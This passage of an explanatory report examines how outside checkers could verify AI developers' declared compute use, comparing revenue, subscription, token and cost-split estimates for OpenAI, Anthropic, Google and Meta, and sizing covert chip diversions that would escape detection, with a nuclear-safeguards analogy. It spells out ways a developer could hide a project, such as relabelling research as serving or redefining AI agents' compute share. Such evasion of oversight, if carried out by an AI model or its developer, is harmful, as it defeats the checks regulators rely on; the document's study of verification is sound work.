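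Office software can cause the opposite error. Suppose a company adds an assistant to a suite with 100 million users and raises the monthly fee by $2. Revenue rises by $200 million a month, which at a serving margin of 50 per cent would pay for about 68,000 H100e. If only 10 million people use the assistant and each sends 10 messages a day, they need about 9,000 H100e, even at the 8 chip-seconds per message derived from OpenAI's costs. The other 90 million pay for the assistant but don't use it. The company could therefore declare about 59,000 more chips than its users need, and the declaration would still seem consistent with its revenue.

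### A subscription used to its limit

Subscriptions combine both problems, because some subscribers hardly use what they pay for and others use tokens worth many times their fee. In June 2026, SemiAnalysis bought plans from OpenAI and Anthropic and ran long coding and agent tasks until it reached each plan's weekly limit. TechSpot reports that the tokens from a $200 ChatGPT plan would have cost up to $14,000 a month at API prices, and those from a $200 Claude plan about $8,000. Codesota (2026) lists the results for all six plans. The table adds the share of the limit at which SemiAnalysis estimates the developer stops making money.

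| Plan | Monthly price | API value at the limit | Break-even use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Pro | $20 | $400 | 20% |
| Claude Max 5x | $100 | $2,000 | 20% |
| Claude Max 20x | $200 | $8,000 | 10% |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | $700 | 11.4% |
| ChatGPT Pro 5x | $100 | $3,500 | 11.4% |
| ChatGPT Pro 20x | $200 | $14,000 | 5.7% |

TechSpot's headline treats the $14,000 as OpenAI's cost, but it is what an API customer would pay for the same tokens. The cost that SemiAnalysis assumed can be worked out from the break-even figures:

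break-even use = monthly price ÷ (API value at the limit × serving cost as a share of API price)

The serving cost works out to about 25 per cent of the API price for all six plans. A subscriber who used the $14,000 plan to its limit would therefore cost OpenAI about $3,500 a month.

Even that estimate may be too high. In a July podcast, transcribed in Chinese in 许's *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a SemiAnalysis analyst puts Anthropic's margin on API sales at 85 per cent or more. If OpenAI's margin were the same, its heaviest subscriber would cost it $2,100, and the break-even point would rise from 5.7 to 9.5 per cent. *The Real Cost of an AI Token* (2026), a blog post on herman-thoughts.pages.dev, estimates hardware costs of $1.33 per million tokens for GPT-5.5, which sold for $30 per million output tokens. At that ratio, the heaviest subscriber would cost about $620. But the post uses the same $1.33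 for two Claude models, and the sizes of all three models are secret. Codesota gets an even lower cost, 1.4 per cent of the API price, by assuming that OpenAI breaks even on its heaviest users, but nobody outside the company knows whether it does.

API value also changes with prices, even when the compute stays the same. If the plan's token limit didn't change, coding worth $14,000 in June was worth only about $3,900 by the end of September because of cuts to Sol's prices.

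### How much subscribers use on average

To estimate chip use from subscription numbers, a checker needs the average share of the limit that subscribers use. Each plan needs its own average, which has to include people who forget to cancel. A small error in the average can change the estimate a lot. If all of OpenAI's 50 million subscribers were on ChatGPT Plus and serving cost a quarter of the API price, each percentage point of the limit used would take about 60,000 H100e, at $2 per H100e-hour.

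Spending by companies that pay by the token gives some idea of ordinary use. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude Enterprise users who don't write code average less than $75 a month. *Private Company Research Note* (claudefinancials.pages.dev), a less reliable source, reports that programmers at large companies use about $150 to $250 of Claude Code a month. On subscriptions, the same usage would be up to 19 per cent of Claude Pro's limit for the first group and 8 to 13 per cent of Max 5x's for the second, both below the break-even point.

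People who choose the $200 plans probably use much more, because they pay nothing extra for another task and anyone with modest needs would choose a cheaper plan. In the podcast, one SemiAnalysis analyst describes start-ups that buy several personal subscriptions and add another whenever they reach a limit. Another analyst is fairly sure that average use of the most expensive plans is well above break-even for both developers, but gives no number.

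### The effect on an estimate from revenue

Suppose a developer earns $100 million a month, half from the API and half from subscriptions, and a checker assumes a serving margin of 50 per cent on all of it. The checker concludes that the developer spends $50 million a month on serving, which pays for about 34,000 H100e at $2 an hour each. The table shows what the developer might spend if the 50 per cent margin is correct for the API.

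| Monthly serving cost | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| API customers | $25 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| Subscribers | $12.5 million | $50 million | $100 million |
| Free users | $0 | $15 million | $30 million |
| Total | $37.5 million | $90 million | $155 million |
| H100e | 26,000 | 62,000 | 106,000 |

In the low case, subscribers use a quarter of the break-even amount and the developer has no free users. In the middle case, subscribers use the break-even amount, and in the high case they use twice that. The high case also includes $30 million for free users, the same share of revenue as OpenAI's $3.9 billion in 2025. Across the three cases, the developer's true serving compute is between 0.75 and 3.1 times what the checker estimated from revenue. Assistants built into search could push the multiple above this range, since they may require more chips without adding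 revenue.

The high case is probably rare, because it would mean a developer spent $155 on serving for every $100 it earned. OpenAI spent about $64 per $100 in 2025, which would be 1.3 times the checker's estimate. The $64 figure depends on how OpenAI divides its costs, however.

In the example from the beginning, a developer declared 500,000 H100e for serving and the checker estimated that its customers needed 350,000. If that estimate had come from revenue alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 260,000 to 1.1 million, so the developer could be telling the truth or using nearly half of the declared chips for something else.

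## Developers' own accounts of where compute goes

A checker compares estimates like these with what the developer declares. The ideal declaration would list the chip-hours that went to each use. Developers have so far given only fragments, mostly in dollars, and often in documents for investors that journalists later saw. These are the fullest figures for OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Developer | Period | Compute bill | R&D | Serving customers | Serving share |
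|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $6.8 billion | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $16.3 billion | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about half |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $6.8 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | most | less than $3 billion | less than a third |

Customers did not clearly account for more than half of the compute in any of these periods. Evidence about customers can test only the serving column, so it leaves at least half of each company's compute bill untested.

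### OpenAI in 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI gave investors a breakdown of its costs for the year. It listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute that OpenAI was amortising, or spreading across the accounts of several years. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI spread the research cost over two years, so actual spending on research compute was $2 billion. On that assumption, training and research together took $5 billion of a total of nearly $7 billion, and inference took 26 per cent. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, training and research took $6 billion and inference's share was 23 per cent.

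Epoch AI combines training and research because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates them. It also warns that the documents contain projections for the last quarter of 2024. The leaked documents described earlier give higher figures. The audited accounts show a cost of revenue of $2.65 billion, and the billing documents show $3.77 billion of inference. At $2 per H100e-hour, Epoch AI's figure would pay for an average of 103,000 H100e, the audited figure for 151,000 and the billing figure for 215,000. The billing figure probably includes internal inference, as the 2025 billing figures seem to, but a checker with only one of the three documents couldn't tell how much its figure covered.

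The R&D figure is even harder to check. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, probably the most expensive model of that period, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The middle of these ranges gives about $400 million. The highest values give about $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of the R&D bill. Even with high estimates for every other model that OpenAI released or announced in those months, more than half of the $5 billion must have been spent on other things, such as experiments, trial runs and unreleased models. Outsiders can estimate the cost of training a released model from its size and the data centre used, but they have no similar information about experiments.

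Epoch AI puts OpenAI's R&D compute for 2025 at about $8 billion, half of the total. The leaked accounts suggest a larger share. They show payments to Microsoft of $17.2 billion, of which $10.6 billion, or 62 per cent, falls under research and development. If the rest includes the $2.6 billion that OpenAI probably owed Microsoft as a share of its revenue, excluding that sum raises the R&D share to 73 per cent. Some of the research payments may have bought things other than computing, and OpenAI also rented chips from other companies.

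### Anthropic's stock-market filing

Before Anthropic published its accounts, Epoch AI pieced together the company's 2025 spending from press reports. Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion on training models, and its gross margin was 40 per cent on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies $2.7 billion for inference. Because the inference figure is itself calculated from revenue and gross margin, it can't independently check the revenue formula.

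The filing of October 2026 gives firmer totals. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 and $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, EconoTimes reports. Sacra puts the cost for the first nine months of 2025 at $4.381 billion. The leaked total of $6.8 billion for 2025 in the press reports therefore seems about right, since it implies spending of $2.4 billion in the fourth quarter, after about $2.0 billion in the third.

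According to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, most of Anthropic's 2026 compute bill went to R&D and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. This split is less certain than the total because the serving share is an estimate. A third of the $8.945 billion bill is $2.98 billion, so on revenue of $16.286 billion the estimate implies a serving margin of more than 81 per cent. That would be twice the margin for 2025 and above the 77 per cent that Anthropic had projected for 2028.

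Anthropic's margin certainly rose, however the company divides its costs. Revenue grew 14-fold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the compute bill grew less than fourfold. Even if the whole bill had gone on serving customers, the margin would have been 45 per cent. A checker who relied on the 2025 margin of 40 per cent would have put the cost of serving at $9.8 billion, more than Anthropic spent on compute for all purposes. At $2 an hour, that would pay for 1.12 million H100e, while the reported split implies fewer than 343,000. Because the margin was a few months out of date, the checker might have wrongly concluded that Anthropic was serving customers from hidden data centres.

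The reported split may also define serving narrowly. If R&D uses "most" of the compute and customers use "less than a third", some may fall into another category, such as compute for free users counted under sales and marketing. If Anthropic books free users' compute there, its true margin on everything it serves is lower.

A split like this leaves little room to hide diverted chips in the serving line. The whole line is worth fewer than 343,000 H100e, although the revenue could have paid for several times as many. A developer with a forbidden project would have at least as much room in the R&D line. But Anthropic and OpenAI produced these figures when they had no reason to disguise research. If a government banned some kinds of research, a developer might start reporting R&D chips as serving chips. The accounts from before the ban would then give a checker a baseline for spotting the change.

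Anthropic added third-quarter results in an amendment of 2 November. Revenue was $16.956 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Sacra puts the quarter's total compute bill at $9.863 billion, so the $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity made up about half of it. If all the capacity cost $2 per H100e-hour, the bill would pay for an average of 2.23 million H100e. If the short-term chips cost $5 per H100e-hour and the others $2, it would pay for 1.55 million, so the price assumption alone changes the estimate by 680,000.

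Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, lists $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. These extend far into the future and don't show how many chips Anthropic has now. The quarterly figures are unaudited, and the prospectus was still preliminary.

### Google and Meta

Google and Meta have described their compute by department. The finance chief of Alphabet, Google's parent company, said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025 and that 2026 would be similar. Epoch AI explains that this half includes chips that Google rents to other companies, including Anthropic, and most business use of Google's Gemini models. The other half includes Google DeepMind's research, the consumer chatbot, search and advertising. Both halves therefore include some serving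 compute, so a checker can't work out total serving compute from the split.

Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, which includes the AI systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI laboratory used between a third and four fifths of the company's compute at the end of 2025. A declaration from Meta would need a rule for recommendation systems, which respond to users all day but have little to do with chatbots. If Meta counted them as serving, its declared serving compute could include hundreds of thousands of chips for which no token count or subscription exists.

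### One week at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to slow down together. Days later, the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates compute. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. He adds that Anthropic described its methods so that other developers could take the same measurements.

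Anthropic estimated that from 13 to 20 July, AI-driven research took about 12 per cent of its R&D compute and safety work about 6 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Because both percentages are shares of R&D compute alone, they can't be used to calculate how much of the company's total compute went to customers.

If R&D took two thirds of the bill in the first half of 2026, it cost about $6 billion, enough to pay for about 690,000 H100e at $2 an hour or 530,000 at $2.60. On this rough estimate, AI-driven research would have used 63,000 to 82,000 H100e and safety work 32,000 to 41,000. The fleet was probably larger in July than the half-year average, so the true numbers may be higher. The lower figure for AI-driven research is about four times the number of chips used to train Llama 3 405B.

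The 12 per cent is especially relevant to a rule on autonomous agents because it is a developer's own figure for AI-driven research. Anthropic gave limits on AI research agents' share of compute as one example of a use for such measurements. But a limit would need a precise definition of that share. Suppose an agent uses 10 chips to plan an experiment and then starts a training job on 1,000 others. The agent's share is 10 chips if the developer counts only the agent's own tokens, and 1,010 if it counts everything the agent set in motion. A developer could stay under a limit by switching from the second definition to the first. The categories of AI-driven research and safety research may also overlap, since agents can do safety research.

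A single week is also a small sample. A large training run that began or ended that week would have changed both percentages even if the agents did the same work. Anthropic expects the numbers to shift if developers agree to slow down.

Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor these figures from inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of such access. METR, an organisation that studies the abilities and risks of AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing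 it wouldn't necessarily have settled the question.

### Why internal inference is the hardest term

Serving customers leaves records with people outside the company, and the final training run of a large model produces a model. Internal inference often does neither. It also runs on the same chips as customer traffic, with much the same software and sometimes the same model.

Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models and agents, alternates between two steps. First the model attempts many tasks, which is inference, and a program or another model scores the attempts. Then the chips adjust the model's weights to make the successful behaviour more likely.

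Suppose a model attempts 10,000 tasks 64 times each and writes 20,000 tokens per attempt, or 12.8 billion tokens in all. At DeepSeek's decode speed of 1,850 tokens a second per chip, this takes about 1,900 chip-hours. Adjusting the weights takes about three times as many operations per token, but the chips can process the tokens in each attempt in parallel, as in prefill. For a model of DeepSeek's size, adjusting the weights takes about 1,300 chip-hours at 30 per cent of the H100's on-paper speed. Inference therefore makes up 59 per cent of the chip-hours, or 74 per cent if the developer discards half of the attempts before adjusting the weights.

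Producing synthetic data, text that one model writes to train another, is also inference. It can be valuable without needing many chips. At the same decode speed, about 2,100 chips could write 10 trillion tokens in a month. That is less than half a per cent of a declared 500,000 H100e for serving, far below the error of any method described so far. A much larger model might need ten times as many chips, and that use would still be hard to notice.

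Evaluations use inference because testers run each new version of a model through large sets of tasks. Research agents also use inference, and their use is growing fastest. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use, measured at API prices, has recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, agents that used 1 per cent of a company's R&D compute would use 64 per cent six months later, so the growth can't continue for long. Because API prices fell over the summer, the number of tokens may have grown even faster than the value. Anthropic's 12 per cent figure from July could easily be out of date. Rijo reports that in November the company warned investors that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

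An honest developer will also find uses of compute that fit two categories:

| Activity | Reason to call it serving | Reason to call it R&D |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers write code with the public product | It runs on the same machines as customers' requests | The code is for the next model |
| Some customers receive a new model as a test | They get the answers they asked for | The developer learns which model is better |
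| Free users let the developer train on their chats | They get answers | The chats become training data |
| An agent rewrites the software that runs the chatbot | Customers get faster answers | The work is engineering research |

The amounts can be large. For example, OpenAI's leaked documents seem to imply 160,000 H100e of research inference. A developer could move compute on this scale from one line of its declaration to another by changing a definition, without customers noticing.

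### Chips that change jobs during the day

An annual or even a monthly split also doesn't show how capacity moves between uses. Other developers have the same reasons as DeepSeek to use the chips that serve customers for research at night. Tech Brew (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic was metering customers' tokens on weekdays from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern time, which is only 30 of the 168 hours in a week. If Anthropic has just enough capacity during those hours, it probably has some to spare at other times.

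Internal inference is well suited to filling such gaps. Practice runs for reinforcement learning don't need quick answers, so a developer can stop them when customers return in the morning. If the chips already hold the right model, switching them from serving customers to practice runs may only require sending different requests.

Suppose a developer has 500,000 H100e in its customer service at the busiest hour and customers use 82 per cent of that on average, as at DeepSeek. About 92,000 H100e are then free on average. The developer could honestly declare the same fleet in two ways:

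| Basis of the declaration | Serving | R&D |
|---|---|---|
| Chips assigned to the customer service | 500,000 | 0 |
| Actual chip-hours, with research at night | 408,000 | 92,000 |

A checker with a perfect estimate of customer use would find a residual of 92,000 on the first basis and zero on the second. An inspector who visited at the busiest hour would see all 500,000 chips serving customers and might take this as proof of the first declaration, while one who visited in the middle of the night might suspect the developer of hiding a large research programme.

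Developers also move capacity over weeks or months. Tech Brew reports that OpenAI dropped its video model Sora partly to free up compute, and that Google restricted free access to Gemini 3 after a surge in demand in November 2025. Each company could then use the chips for other customers or for research. A full-year declaration averages over these changes.

### Declared totals and outside estimates

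Outsiders can check a developer's total compute more easily than how it is divided among uses. Epoch AI estimated from spending that OpenAI had 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025 (90 per cent range 1.14 to 2.41 million), close to the 1.74 million it estimated from electrical power. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, when spending gave 506,000 and power gave 384,000. Epoch AI trusts the power figures more because OpenAI disclosed its power for the end of each year, while annual spending has to be converted into the size of the fleet on one day.

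Although the power and spending figures agree for 2025, the total isn't fully independent of OpenAI, because the power figures come from the company and the spending figures come from reports about its finances. Nvidia provides some outside evidence. It told investors that an "AI research and deployment company", the phrase OpenAI uses to describe itself, had accounted for a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue through cloud services. But Nvidia gave no number, so its statement only supports the general claim that the fleet is very large.

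The two methods agree less closely for Anthropic. The power estimate, which starts from OpenAI's memo about its competitor, puts Anthropic's data centres at about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, but Anthropic's cloud bill that year was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Epoch AI's suggested explanations include cheaper chips from Google and Amazon, growth late in the year, and different accounting. If Anthropic's fleet grew at a steady percentage rate from Epoch AI's estimate of 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.19 million a year later, it averaged about 560,000. The company would then have paid about $1.38 per H100e-hour, a third less than OpenAI. A checker who assumed $2 would have estimated an average of only 388,000 H100e.

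Data centers also provide evidence of Anthropic's total compute. Epoch AI estimates that the campus Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably also uses an Amazon site in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100e. Together with the Nvidia and Google chips that Anthropic rents, these sites make a total of over a million H100e plausible. They would also make it hard for Anthropic to declare a fleet of only 300,000. But buildings and power lines don't show whether the chips are serving customers or running research agents.

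## How large a diversion the comparison could reveal

Every method described so far estimates how much capacity customers use by multiplying or dividing several uncertain numbers. The larger the combined error, the more chips a developer could divert before the comparison showed anything unusual.

### How errors combine

The token method needs four numbers: how many tokens the developer processes, what share of them don't come from a cache, how fast a chip works, and what share of the day it is busy. Suppose a checker knows each within a factor of 1.5, so that the true value probably lies between two thirds of the estimate and one and a half times the estimate. If all four errors pointed the same way, the result would be wrong by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about five times. Independent errors partly offset each other, and the usual rule is to add the squares of their logarithms:

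combined factor = e^√(a² + b² + c² + d²)

Here a, b, c and d are the natural logarithms of the four factors. The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, so the square root is 0.81 and the combined factor is about 2.25. If the estimate is 350,000 H100e, the true figure could then be anywhere from 156,000 to 788,000. A declaration of 500,000 is well within that range.

Learning one of the four numbers exactly, such as from an audit, only reduces the uncertainty from a factor of 2.25 to 2.02. The least certain number affects the result most. If a checker knows three of the numbers within 10 per cent and the fourth within a factor of three, the result is still uncertain by a factor of three.

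Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's fleet shows how the rule works with real inputs. The estimate's four main uncertainties are what OpenAI's published power figure covers, how accurate that figure is, how much power the servers lose to overheads, and how long new chips take to go into service. Each could change the estimate by 15 to 20 per cent. If all four errors went the same way, the estimate would be wrong by a factor of 1.9, whereas the rule gives a factor of 1.38 and Epoch AI's own simulation gives about 1.32. Estimates of serving compute are less accurate because their inputs, such as the serving margin and the speed per chip, are much less certain than a power figure.

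### Why agreement between methods proves less than it seems

A checker could try to reduce the error by averaging several methods. Three independent estimates, each good to a factor of 2.25, would have an average good to about 1.6. But the methods described so far are not independent, because they share many of their inputs:

| Shared input | Estimates that depend on it |
|---|---|
| Price of a chip-hour | Serving compute from revenue; free users' compute from their cost; fleet size from spending |
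| DeepSeek's measured speeds | Serving compute from tokens, from prices and from user numbers |
| The developer's own division of its compute bill | Serving margin; cost of free users; the declaration itself |
| Press reports about the developer's finances | Revenue, margin and total spending |

If DeepSeek's speeds are three times too high for OpenAI's models, the estimates from tokens, prices and users will all be too low by a factor of three, yet they may agree closely. If half of the variance (the average squared error) is common to all three methods, averaging them only reduces the error factor from 2.25 to 1.94, and averaging any number of such methods couldn't reduce it below 1.77.

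Modellers have to guess how strongly the errors in their inputs are correlated. To estimate Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2024, Epoch AI used spending figures for 2024 and 2025, both from the news outlet The Information, and assumed a correlation of 0.5 between their errors. For Google, it treated the numbers of Nvidia chips and of Google's own chips as independent. It noted, however, that the errors could go in the same direction if Google's total was wrong, or in opposite directions if Google had bought more of one kind and fewer of the other.

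Some errors cancel when they affect both parts of a share. Suppose a checker assumes a price of $2 per chip-hour to estimate both the fleet from total spending and serving compute from serving costs. If the true price is $3, both estimates are 50 per cent too high, but the share of the fleet that serves customers is still correct. The error would not cancel this way if the checker estimated the fleet from a power figure and serving compute from revenue. So independent sources are better for confirming a total, but a share is often more accurate when both parts come from the same source.

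### The smallest diversion that would show

A checker could raise an alarm when the declared serving compute is above the top of the estimate's 90 per cent range, which would happen to 5 per cent of honest developers by chance. If the estimate is uncertain by a factor of 1.5, the alarm goes off when the developer declares more than 1.5 times the estimate.

A developer that declared exactly 1.5 times what its customers used would trigger the alarm only half the time, because the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. To trigger it 95 per cent of the time, the declaration would have to be 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5) times what customers used. The table shows what this means for a developer that declares 500,000 H100e for serving.

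| The checker knows serving compute within | Diversion that triggers an alarm half the time | Diversion that triggers an alarm 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24,000 H100e | 46,000 H100e |
| 10% | 45,000 | 87,000 |
| 25% | 100,000 | 180,000 |
| A factor of 1.5 | 167,000 | 278,000 |
| A factor of 2.25 | 278,000 | 401,000 |

In the opening example, the estimate was 350,000 and the residual 150,000. That residual would trigger an alarm only if the checker knew serving compute to within a factor of 1.43.

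A checker can make the test stricter by assuming that the developer uses its chips very efficiently, but then a larger number of honest developers will fail it. Baker and colleagues discuss this problem for inspectors who verify a developer's declared operations. If the inspectors assume that chips reach 50 per cent of their theoretical speed and an honest developer reaches only 30 per cent, its declared work accounts for only 60 per cent of its chip-hours. If they assume 30 per cent and the developer secretly reaches 50 per cent, it can hide 40 per cent of its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best efficiency achievable in practice and helping developers reach it, perhaps with compensation.

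### What a covert project needs

Suppose a developer with a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, 1.74 million H100e, secretly uses 5 per cent of it for 90 days. That is 87,000 H100e. At 30 per cent of their on-paper speed, they perform

87,000 chips × 7.8 million seconds × 1,979 trillion operations a second × 0.30 ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ operations

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The covert project could therefore train a model with four times that many operations. An efficiency of 30 per cent is not especially optimistic, since Baker and colleagues write that training commonly reaches about 50 per cent of the theoretical maximum. If the developer trained with 16-bit numbers, which halve an H100's theoretical speed, 50 per cent of the lower speed would still give more than 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

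The diversion is small compared with the errors in the compute estimates. Epoch AI's range for the whole fleet extends more than 450,000 H100e on either side of the central estimate, over five times the size of the diversion. Checking the compute declared for serving customers alone would help only if the checker could estimate the true figure accurately. If customers used 840,000 H100e and the developer declared 927,000, a checker would have to know the true figure to within about 10 per cent to have an even chance of noticing the discrepancy.

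Many projects would need fewer chips:

| Project | H100e needed | Share of a 1.74-million fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁶ training operations in 90 days | 87,000 | 5% |
| 10²⁶ operations in 90 days | 21,700 | 1.2% |
| 10²⁶ operations in a year | 5,300 | 0.3% |
| 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data in a month, at DeepSeek's speed | 2,100 | 0.1% |

A developer may not have to train a new model. It could use further reinforcement learning to turn the capable model it already offers customers into an autonomous agent. The practice round described earlier took about 3,200 chip-hours for a model of DeepSeek's size. The 5 per cent project has 188 million chip-hours, enough for nearly 59,000 such rounds, or about 5,900 with a model that needs ten times as much compute to run.

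Running finished agents can take even less compute. Sacra's *Anthropic* describes a biology project, reported by Anthropic in September 2026, in which about 950 agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours, or about 2,800 tokens a second. Even if all of these were output tokens, two chips could produce them at DeepSeek's speed. With a model ten times slower, 100,000 such agents would need about 1,600 chips, which is too few to detect with any estimate based on revenue or user numbers.

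### Three quarters at Anthropic

Anthropic's accounts for 2026 can be used to test how often an honest developer would look suspicious. No rule restricted what Anthropic did with its chips that year, so it had no reason to disguise their use. The simplest check is revenue divided by the compute bill, which needs no assumption about the price or speed of a chip:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
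|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Sacra gives the revenue figures and the ratios for the second and third quarters. The first-quarter compute bill follows from the half-year total.

A checker who took the second quarter as normal would expect the third quarter's revenue to need $8.2 billion of compute. The other $1.7 billion would pay for about 390,000 H100e at $2 an hour, or 300,000 at $2.60. That is three to four times as many as the 5 per cent project would use, so the checker would have raised a serious false alarm.

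The opposite mistake was possible one quarter earlier, when sales grew fast enough to hide a very large diversion. At the first quarter's ratio of revenue to compute spending, the second quarter's revenue would have justified a compute bill of $8.3 billion. Anthropic could have spent another $2.7 billion on compute, enough for about 620,000 H100e at $2 an hour, without revenue per dollar of compute falling below its first-quarter level.

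According to Rijo, Anthropic's amended stock-market filing attributes the third-quarter operating loss primarily to $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. The donation charges affect profit but not the compute bill, so of the two, only the higher price of the short-term compute can help explain the lower ratio.

If Anthropic bought all its compute at long-term prices in the second quarter, short-term capacity would have had to cost about 52 per cent more than the rest to bring the bill to $8.2 billion. That premium is plausible, since Google's deal with SpaceX costs more than twice the typical 2025 price of $2. If Anthropic was already buying some expensive short-term capacity then, the premium would have had to rise further to explain the whole change.

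Lower prices for customers explain another part. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Adding that back raises the ratio from 1.72 to 1.78, about a sixth of the way to 2.08, and lowers the required premium on short-term compute to 40 per cent. Renting the 5 per cent project's 87,000 H100e for 90 days at $2 an hour would cost $376 million, so an ordinary round of price cuts affected Anthropic's revenue by more than the project would cost.

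The pace of growth matters too, because Anthropic orders most of its capacity long before it knows its sales. Its filing describes revenue as "primarily consumption-based", with much of it not under long-term contract (quoted in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*). Customers can therefore use much more or less in a quarter while the contracted part of the compute bill hardly changes. Revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, and *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) calls the reason the biggest open question about the company's finances.

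These explanations fit the numbers, but they come from Anthropic and concern what the chips cost, not whether they were used to serve customers or run experiments. Sacra warns that the ratio includes spending beyond serving customers, and most of Anthropic's compute goes to R&D. A large training run in the third quarter would have lowered the ratio just as expensive capacity would.

The ratio will probably keep changing for reasons unrelated to diversion. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity, and that TechCrunch considers the fall in margins more likely temporary than lasting. But Sacra reports that $69.8 billion of Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases falls due in the 12 months after September. If that became the year's compute bill, Anthropic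 would need about $120 billion of revenue to keep the ratio at 1.72. Its third-quarter revenue equals $68 billion a year.

Accounting will also change the ratio. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that Anthropic used to buy mostly cloud services, which it recorded as expenses when the capacity became available. It is now leasing more equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases through Broadcom, and it records these leases more like investments. The same chips could therefore add a different amount to the quarterly bill depending on the type of contract.

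A checker can't tell from only three quarters how much the ratio normally varies. But to avoid the false alarm, the threshold would have to allow a fall of at least 17 per cent, which in the third quarter amounted to $1.7 billion of compute.

### The comparison with nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. At a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium, they check whether the operator has removed any plutonium for weapons. Operators measure what enters and leaves the plant and periodically take an inventory of what is inside. Inspectors then calculate

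material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The gap is almost never exactly zero, because every measurement has an error and some material sticks to pipes and tanks. So the inspectors compare the gap with its standard error, the typical size of the gap that measurement errors alone would produce. If they raise an alarm when the gap exceeds 1.65 standard errors, they will raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when nothing has been diverted. A diversion of 3.3 standard errors will trigger the alarm 95 per cent of the time.

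Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, which contain about 8 tonnes of plutonium. For reprocessing plants, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, expects a standard error of about 1 per cent of the plutonium processed. With one balance a year at full output, the test would work out like this:

| Quantity | Plutonium |
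|---|---|
| Processed in a year | 8,000 kg |
| Standard error | 80 kg |
| Gap that triggers an alarm | 132 kg |
| Diversion that triggers an alarm 95% of the time | 263 kg |
| Amount the IAEA considers enough for one bomb | 8 kg |

An operator could therefore take enough plutonium each year for several bombs without triggering the alarm, even though the measurements are accurate to 1 per cent. To compensate, the IAEA draws up balances more often and uses cameras, seals and its own instruments, so its chance of catching a diversion is better than the table suggests.

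Compute has the same problem of scale. A 5 per cent error in OpenAI's fleet was about 19,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 87,000 a year later, while the 10²⁶ threshold did not change. But the commercial estimates are far less accurate than the plutonium measurements. If a checker knew serving compute with a standard error of 1 per cent, a diversion of about 16,000 H100e out of a declared 500,000 would trigger an alarm 95 per cent of the time. A check with that accuracy would catch a 90-day project of 10²⁶ operations if the developer declared the project's chips as serving.

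Chips are good candidates for material accounting. Baker and colleagues compare compute with the other resources AI developers need, such as data, algorithms, staff, electricity and water. High-end chips have fewer unrelated uses than most of these, so inspectors can account for them without examining much unrelated activity. Chips also take up a lot of space, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide.

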